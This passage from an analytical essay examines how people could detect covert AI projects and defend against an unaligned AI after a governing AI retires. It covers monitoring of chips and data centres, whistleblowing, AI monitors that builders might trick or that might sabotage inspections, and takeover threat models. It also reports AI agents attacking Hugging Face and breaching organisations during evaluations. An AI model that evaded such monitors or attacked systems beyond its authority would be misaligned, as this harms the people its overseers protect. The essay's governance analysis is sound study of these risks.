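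The successors may hope to keep the best of these models and use them to police everyone else. At present such a lead would be short. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Epoch AI had found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

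These companies compete openly, and they can hire one another's staff and train on the answers of rival models. An enforced ban would presumably slow the followers, but successors with only a slightly better model than everyone else should expect to lose their lead within months. They need either safeguards that work against an equal model or a way to stop others from catching up.

### Whether people can lose the knowledge

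Research is much harder to take back than hardware, but people do forget how to do things. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that humanity could in a qualified sense uninvent the bomb. They define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents or computer files, and tacit knowledge as what people have not written down and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers retire without training anyone, their tacit knowledge disappears, and later builders have to recreate it.

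The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence on how hard the bomb was to design and copy. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, although part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Decades later, American designers insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace their judgement, and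 only a few dozen designers were fully experienced.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory supports this caveat. According to Nautilus, three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons managed to design one from unclassified sources. However, they didn't have to make plutonium or machine parts, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the results of the tests they proposed. So the historical evidence suggests that losing tacit knowledge delays a new builder by years, perhaps as many as the original invention took, but does not stop the builder permanently.

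Some of this also applies to training a new AI from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. If a value-extrapolating AI did all AI research itself for fifty years, hardly anyone would have practical experience when it stepped down. But the successors would then lack people who could recognise a dangerous project. A small group of inspectors could be trained to do this, but they could leak what they knew.

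The argument fails for an AI that somebody already has. A trained model contains skills that nobody can write down as instructions, but anyone who has the model's file can copy it exactly. A thief with the AI's weights needs only suitable chips to run it, whereas Soviet engineers with the American drawings still had to make the bomb. Any surviving model that can do AI research would also preserve the skills of human researchers after the last of them had died. And somebody relearning how to build AI could run many small experiments cheaply, without the plutonium or conspicuous explosion of a nuclear test.

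Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. For AI, that system would include the chips and every model capable of research. Since nobody can prove that the last such model is gone, the successors should expect lost expertise to delay a new unaligned AI but not rely on it alone to prevent one.

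### Restrictions on research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international body would either prohibit each restricted activity or allow it under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would interview researchers and track their employment, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organisations.

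There are precedents for managing dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work, to make them less likely to help other countries build bombs. The successors could offer similar help to people who had learned AI design from the retired AI.

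Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on compute, sometimes suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute still.

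American courts have never settled whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens come up with on their own. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That is a good reply while a race is under way, but successors in a peaceful world might find it much harder to persuade people with it.

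Enforcement may be the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an alternative approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that won't cooperate, and that governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems can do the research, monitoring human researchers will be far less effective.

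The draft would end once certain conditions made AI development safe enough. One condition might be a field of alignment research with years of success. After a value-extrapolating AI has governed, that condition may already be met when it retires. But careless builders could ignore a reliable alignment method, so the AI's successors should also check whether such builders can still complete a dangerous AI.

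### Publishing alignment methods

The opposite policy is to teach everyone how to build an aligned AI. Suppose that without this knowledge 80% of newly completed AIs would be unaligned, and that builders who follow the published methods produce an unaligned AI 5% of the time. If a quarter of builders ignore the methods, the share of unaligned AIs falls to about 24%. Publication reduces the number of unaligned AIs unless it also increases the total number of new AIs by a factor of more than about 3.4.

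Leaving behind methods for making an AI do what its builder wants could well increase the overall risk of unaligned AI. These methods also make AI more useful, which attracts investment. Cautious people who had held back because they could not control an AI might decide to go ahead. The methods would also help a would-be dictator, and an AI that took over the world for one person would still be unaligned with everybody else.

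So publishing the methods is most likely to lower the risk when people can already build a dangerous AI and intend to do so, and when the methods take few resources to use and don't make the AI more capable. It is most likely to raise the risk when a ban is working and the lack of a reliable method is part of what holds builders back.

The planners can publish some findings without publishing others. Tests that detect an AI's hidden goals would help inspectors as well as builders, and would probably give away less than a complete design. But even a warning can help attackers or careless builders. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Similarly, an explanation of why an AI design goes wrong might show a careless builder that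 the design is powerful.

It would be sensible to give the full methods first to inspectors and to any builders the successors have authorised. The case for publishing them becomes stronger as dangerous AI becomes easier to build. Once small groups can build it anyway, publication will hardly speed them up, and may prevent some of them from making a fatal mistake.

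## Detecting a secret attempt before it succeeds

Detection succeeds only if inspectors discover a covert project early enough for the successors to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out before the project is completed and its AI can take over. The time between detection and completion is the warning time.

Nuclear inspectors work to deadlines of this kind. A state with enough plutonium metal might need only a week or two to shape it for a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing first, the agency aims to do so within a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the agency's target of roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. A plan for an AI's retirement likewise needs both a deadline for detecting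 secret attempts and a target probability of detecting them.

### Why faster building weakens the same monitoring

Suppose the monitors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a covert project. The chance that a project escapes them for 24 months is 0.9^24, or about 8%, so they discover 92% of projects that take that long. If builders learn to finish in six months, the same monitors discover only 47%.

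Some of those discoveries come too late. If the successors need three months to confirm a discovery and act on it, the figures are worse:

| Time to build | Discovered before completion | Discovered at least three months before completion | Monthly chance needed to discover 95% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 92% | 89% | 13% |
| 12 months | 72% | 61% | 28% |
| 6 months | 47% | 27% | 63% |
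| 3 months | 27% | 0% | Impossible |

In the earlier three-factor example, the monitors missed 5% of attempts and the yearly risk was 0.25%. If every attempt took six months, the monitors in this table would miss 73% of them. With the other factors unchanged, the yearly risk would rise to about 3.6%, making a catastrophe more likely than not over 20 years.

A covert project can speed up without new chips. If the compute needed to build a dangerous AI falls threefold each year, a hidden cluster that would need 24 months to build one today would need eight months if the project started a year later, and less than three if it started a year after that. The chance of discovering the project before completion would fall from 92% to 57% and then to about a quarter, even with equally good monitoring.

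*Agreements Have a Clock* finds a similar effect in a model of two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Detecting the secret work after ten months is therefore soon enough if the work begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins a year later. If both countries have the same compute, catching up takes only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. The calibration is illustrative, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

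The same model shows why the successors should not settle for deterrence. In its main example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because it expects to rule the world, has a 68% chance of succeeding, and reducing that to 5% takes nearly eight times as much monitoring.

A constant monthly chance also assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all projects each have a 20% chance of being discovered per month, and the rest have no chance. The monitors still discover 10% of new projects in the first month, as before, but they never discover more than half. A long record of catching careless builders is therefore weak evidence that the monitors would catch careful ones.

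If somebody steals a finished AI, the theft itself is the only warning, so the bodies guarding any sealed weights should aim to detect unauthorised access within hours.

### Chips, electricity and buildings

Inspectors can use a register of chips to compare the number made with the number they can find. Customs records provide a partly independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, far more than the 38,000 that could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in a year.

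So trade data can reveal a large diversion, but only after the chips have moved, and they don't show where the chips are now.

The largest data centres are much easier to find. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years of construction, a few thousand builders, more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers track such sites using satellite images that show the cooling equipment. If a dangerous AI needed a site like that, the successors could have a year or more of warning before any of its chips were running.

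A dangerous AI may need much less. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so 38,000 of them draw about 53 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that many small sites could add up to a lot of compute. Even when the researchers have analysed a site perfectly, they may not know who uses it.

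Epoch AI has to work from public sources, but successors with legal powers could also read electricity records and ask the owner of any building with an unexplained 50-megawatt supply to let them in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one layer of evidence among several, because existing lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. A supposedly closed factory with a large power supply might look normal from above, but its electricity use could still stand out. More efficient chips would also weaken this evidence, which is another reason for the retiring AI not to leave them behind.

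### Checks inside declared sites

A declared data centre can still do prohibited work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) analysed how states could check one another's compliance with several possible agreements, deliberately making pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would show that a country is following the rules while keeping its most important secrets secure. After the AI retires, inspectors will have another reason to see as little as possible, because anyone who studies a powerful model in detail may learn how to build one.

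*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, some in the chips, some in separate devices around them, and some that depend on people. Network taps, which are separate devices, record some of the traffic between machines. Inspectors can then rerun part of the declared job on hardware they trust and compare the results with the record. An operator who claims to be answering customers' questions but is training a model would have to produce a false job that matches the record. Electricity sensors give a separate estimate of how much computing the site has done. Since these methods fail in different ways, an operator who evades one may still be caught by another.

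Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a 2026 plan for an agreement between the United States and China, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The cost of monitoring seems modest, at less than $10 billion for the first hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

Most of these checks do little to detect research on small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team would usually need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale. Inspectors who miss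 the research may therefore still catch the team when it tries to use the results.

### People who know about the project

A covert project needs staff, and any staff member may report it. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance per month of doing so, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that someone reports the project in a given month is 63%. With 50 it is about 5%, and with 5 it is 0.5%. Whistleblowing is therefore a strong safeguard against large human projects, but it becomes much weaker once AI systems can do most of the work.

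The successors can raise the chance that each person reports. Scher suggests secure and anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Leaders could also tell officials publicly that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

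Inspectors could also question researchers, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening. A retiring AI might leave behind a lie detector that works, which would make interviews far more useful but would also be very useful to a dictator.

Intelligence agencies can look for projects that nobody has declared or reported. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and prohibited interference with them. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.

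*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will produce a flood of noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. But counterintelligence services may also use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet those sources, so spies may not reliably replace whistleblowers when projects become small.

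A tip is only useful if somebody can follow it up quickly. Scher proposes international search warrants and points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. No member has used this right, perhaps because there was never a good enough reason or because governments were afraid of being wrong in public. The successors should make such inspections routine, with some sites chosen at random, so that asking for one is not an accusation.

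### Estimates of how long a covert project could stay hidden

The most detailed recent estimates come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. As quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, *AI 2040* estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate at the time was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

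Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough. A reader of its blog replied that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the covert project failed.

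These estimates offer little reassurance about the period after a superintelligent AI retires, because the covert project in the scenario has to discover much of what it needs to know. After the retirement, a builder might start from leaked methods or one of the old AI's models. If the method were already known and the training run needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1.5 million H100s could finish it in about nine days. *Introducing Plan A* also acknowledges that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

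One commenter on *AI 2040* thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would expose a covert project in a world that had destroyed its chip factories, but did not say how long that would take. Nobody seems to have published a well-supported estimate of the chance of discovery per month, which is the number the successors most need. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

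### Three historical cases and the incidents of 2026

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the ban took effect in 1975. But it secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and outsiders could not confirm what had happened. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

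CFC-11, a gas once used in making insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen since about 2012, when they should have been falling. It had taken about six years to discover the increase, and it took another year for other scientists to trace about half of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

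Nuclear tests are far easier to detect. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a bomb with a yield below one kiloton. The international monitoring network had seismic readings within minutes and sent its first data to governments in about two hours. Two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon from the test.

The hours it took to detect the North Korean nuclear test are a poor guide to detecting secret AI projects. A training run doesn't produce seismic waves that can be detected around the world, as an underground nuclear explosion does. A nuclear test also happens after the bomb has been built. An unaligned AI might take over soon after it is completed, so detecting it that late would give no warning time.

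Accounting for chips is like tracking emissions of CFC-11. Scientists could see that global emissions were higher than they should have been long before they could identify a factory responsible. But unlike the ozone layer, which could recover from six years of extra emissions, people may not recover from one unaligned AI.

Of the three cases, the Soviet programme is probably the closest to a covert AI project. It used ordinary-looking buildings and scientists with legitimate skills, and years of suspicion did not produce enough evidence to stop it. A covert AI project could employ far fewer people, which would make a defector like Pasechnik less likely. Monitoring has improved since the 1980s, and the successors could demand inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention never provided. But all three cases were eventually discovered, so they may make detection look easier than it is.

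AI agents can also act much faster than human conspirators. OpenAI's report of August 2026 describes an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that went back to April. Anthropic may have discovered the breaches well before disclosing them, so they went undetected for three to four months at most. Both companies were running the agents on purpose and could examine their own records, but outside inspectors searching for a covert project could not examine that project's records.

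### When monitoring has to reach individuals

If household equipment becomes powerful enough to build an unaligned AI, anyone with a computer could try. Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes what monitoring everybody might involve. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them.

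Bostrom calculated that if the yearly cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its economic output. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought it might save money, because the police could also use it against ordinary crime.

Camera surveillance is better suited to detecting home-made weapons than attempts to build AI. A camera can see somebody mixing chemicals, but a person starting a training run looks much like a person doing accounts, and the computer may then run unattended for months. The monitors would have to inspect what every computer was doing, which could replace the cameras but would still expose people's letters, medical records and drafts. Uploaded minds would lose even more privacy. Since they run on computers, a monitor that could inspect all their processing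 might be able to read their thoughts.

Bostrom's system would include some privacy protections. It would blur intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. AI systems and people would also watch the officers. These measures would make casual spying harder, but they depend on whoever controls the system. Because everyone would already have a camera on them, a government could find its critics by changing the list of suspicious activities. Such a system would make the lasting world tyranny Caplan describes much easier to maintain.

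Bostrom also considered building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. That would spare people constant surveillance until then, but a dictator would only have to switch it on.

False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose the system wrongly flags one person in a million each day. With eight billion people, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day, or 5.8 million in two years. If one serious attempt occurred in those two years, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.99998% of the time. A thousand officers could probably review all the alarms, at an hour each, but it would be difficult to keep them alert when almost everything they investigate is innocent. If they decided that only a search could settle just 1% of the false alarms, they would search 80 innocent people's homes every day.

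If an AI retires because people want to govern themselves, it would be strange for them to then spend their lives wearing its cameras, though someone who thinks extinction is otherwise almost certain may accept such surveillance. If household equipment will soon be powerful enough to build an unaligned AI, delaying the retirement is probably better than universal surveillance, provided that people can still trust the AI.

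### Who watches once the AI has gone

A value-extrapolating AI in power could read every customs record, electricity meter and inspection report at once. Human inspectors can't, so they will need AI monitors to help them. These could be narrow systems that each handle a limited kind of data and can only raise an alarm. One might compare electricity use with declared work, and another might check a company's code. People would decide whether to investigate.

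Scher describes the main weaknesses of AI code review. Builders may trick the reviewing AI into ignoring a violation. The AI may not be good enough at the job, or it may sabotage the inspection. Inspectors also have to make sure that all code goes through review. Independent bodies should build at least some of the monitors, so that the monitors don't all share a flaw of the retired AI. These bodies could also run drills to measure how many planted violations the monitors catch.

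Monitors will become outdated. A system that has learned to recognise today's training methods may overlook a new one, and a ban on AI research would make it harder to update the monitors. Authorised researchers will therefore have to keep studying new methods under close supervision.

Narrow monitors should be enough while a dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. They would mostly count chips, measure power and compare declared jobs with records, and if one monitor made a mistake, other evidence would remain. Narrow monitors would probably not be enough if any home computer could run a dangerous project. A monitor would then need a broad understanding of what programs do and why people run them to tell a prohibited program from a game, a scientific simulation or an uploaded mind. If the project took only a few days, people would have no time to check the alarm, so the monitor would also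 need the power to stop the computer without waiting for them. That would make it a residual guardian, and the successors would have to trust its goals as well as its ability to detect prohibited programs.

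## Defending against an unaligned AI that has been built

Inspectors will miss some covert projects and find others too late. The successors would then have to defend against a finished AI. In the earlier three-factor example, defence failed against 10% of the attempts that escaped detection. Whether the successors can match that rate depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack.

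### How to measure the balance

A security dilemma arises when the weapons one state buys for its protection frighten its neighbours into buying more. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis thought the dilemma was worse when attack had the advantage, and he gave two tests of whether it does. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state does better with its existing forces by striking first or by waiting.

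Most later work uses the first test. If attackers need to spend $3 million to defeat defences worth $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But the second test matters a great deal with a hidden AI, which can choose when to attack. Defenders who don't know it exists cannot strike first and have to be ready every day.

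### Why extra investment can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defense can change a good deal when both sides double their spending, whereas a fixed ratio of 3 to 1 implies that it stays the same. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half of a border, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful 1940 plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been safer.

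Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. They then ask how F changes as A and D grow together.

One of their examples is an invasion across a front with ten points. Each point can hold at most one unit of force, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, and 0.8 of the attacker's unit gets through. If each has two or three units, 1.2 units get through. With four each, 0.8 gets through again. With five each, nothing does, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit enough force into any one point to break through.

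The other main example is software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not already found and fixed it. If the attacker puts in A units of effort, the defender puts in D, and they search independently, the attacker can expect to find A × (100 − D)/100 useful flaws.

| Flaws the defender has found | Useful flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one useful flaw | Defender's effort per unit of that attacker's effort |
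|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible | None is enough |

A defender who has used 25 times the attacker's resources and found half the flaws can still expect the attacker to have a way in. Greater resources therefore offer limited protection until the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold. First, a fully defended point withstands attack. Second, a defender who invests enough can fully defend every point. Third, a defender who invests less leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

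The models are very simple. Defence does better than the table suggests if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and worse if programmers keep adding new ones. In the models, each side also invests only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds of investment would usually produce the same pattern, but they had not explored this in depth, and the successors would have to play very many rounds.

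### Cyberattack, disease, persuasion and physical force

Software comes closest to meeting the four conditions. In August 2025 DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The finalists found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 61%. Newer systems will presumably find more, but if a defender has found 77 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds four or five can expect one of them to work. Attackers have been improving too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

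Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks during that delay. A retiring AI could help by rewriting the world's most important software and leaving proofs that it works as intended. However, people will write new programs afterwards. If they add 100 flaws a year and find 95 of them, 50 will remain for attackers to look for after ten years. Uploaded minds have the most to lose, because an intruder in their computers could alter or delete them.

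Engineered disease looks harder to defend against. Barnett and Scher use biological weapons as their main example of a technology that is much easier to attack with than to defend against. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the software for screening DNA orders missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions that computer models judged most likely to work, but the remaining 3% might be enough for an AI that could place many orders.

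Vaccines may also come too late. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and the vaccine coalition CEPI hopes to cut that to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a single case would become eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, but an AI could release a virus in many cities at once.

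Defenders can improve their position by protecting the routes an attack could take instead of preparing for each possible attack. Nobody could prepare a vaccine for every possible virus, but viruses have only a few routes into the body. Filtered air and good masks work against unknown airborne viruses as well as known ones, so a world that had them in every building might reach the point where further investment favours defence. A value-extrapolating AI could provide both long before it stepped down.

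Persuasion has no obvious stage of that kind, since people have to listen to others to live and work. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Later that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. These studies measured changes of opinion after short conversations, whereas an AI trying to take over might spend months befriending a guard.

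The successors can at least avoid depending on any one person. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of seven officials, it has a 52% chance of persuading at least one. Requiring five of the seven to agree would help here as much as it does with the key to the sealed AI. But a single argument that persuaded all of them, or a forged order they all believed, would remove most of the protection.

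Physical attacks don't all scale in the same way. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each with a fixed chance of hitting its target. If two interceptors per missile leave a 4% chance that a missile gets through, 100 missiles produce four hits on average and 1,000 produce 40, even though the ship has ten times as many interceptors. Drones might be easier to stop in large numbers, since defending drones could hover around a target and each attack several intruders, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

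Recent wars show both the value of good defences and the danger of gaps. Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, and Israel put its interception rate at about 86%. Earlier that month, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries it had driven close to several Russian air bases, and damaged or destroyed bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. Russia had air defences, but none against small drones launched so close to the bases.

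Defensive technology can also help an attacker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a fear that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would remove the enemy's nuclear deterrent. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such plans and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. But if the successors include several nuclear powers, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quick to fire in a crisis, and an unaligned AI could encourage that fear.

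### Reasons to expect defence to win

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield" against tiny machines that could copy themselves and consume the living world. A fixed wall would not stop them, so the shield would consist of other tiny machines that patrolled the environment and destroyed them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The shield would have to be in place before the threat appeared and recognise threats that nobody had seen before.

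An AI about to retire could build active shields far better than people could. But shielding against an unaligned AI is much harder than shielding against mindless replicators, because the AI can study the shield and look for ways to appear harmless. The more judgement a shield needs, the more it resembles a residual guardian.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme in 2023 called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. The approach suits the AI's retirement because most of these technologies are useful even if no unaligned AI ever appears, and they keep working when nobody is in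 charge. Buterin does not expect defence to be enough in every emergency. In January 2025 he added that the world might also need a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time for defences.

Tabarrok (2023) finds some encouragement in history too. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that new technology seldom tips the balance as far as people predict, citing among other evidence a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend over several centuries. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that this is an interesting kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection seems right. When both sides know who would win, they may never go to war, so deaths can stay low even if the balance has shifted. A record of past wars also cannot include one that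 nobody survived.

The most theoretical argument is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should gain as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99%. A human group could use any plan the AI has. The name comes from game theory, where the same reasoning proves that the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

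Human groups could copy the unaligned AI's plans only with the help of aligned AIs of similar ability, and they would have to trust plans they might not understand. Some plans would also be useless to them. For example, an AI that doesn't need breathable air could gain by poisoning it, but people couldn't respond by poisoning it first. The 99% is an expected share, so it is consistent with a 1% chance that humans lose everything. If a new unaligned AI appeared every ten years and each carried that risk, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

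People might survive even if an unaligned AI defeats them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares a misaligned superintelligence to a bandit or an autocrat. If people can flee to a rival AI, it has a reason not to take too much from them. If they can't flee but the AI is patient, it does better by taxing them every year than by ruining them once. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. This argument holds only if people produce something that the AI could not get more easily without them. After a superintelligence has spent decades automating the factories, people may no longer produce anything like that, and the land and energy they use would then be worth more to the AI than their labour.

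### Reasons to expect one gap to be enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered the same situation in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) and was much less hopeful. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth. In an earlier text, quoted by the forum user Max Ra, Byrnes listed advantages that an out-of-control AGI would have over good ones. It can steal, lie, and start wars or pandemics, and it does not need many people with different goals to agree.

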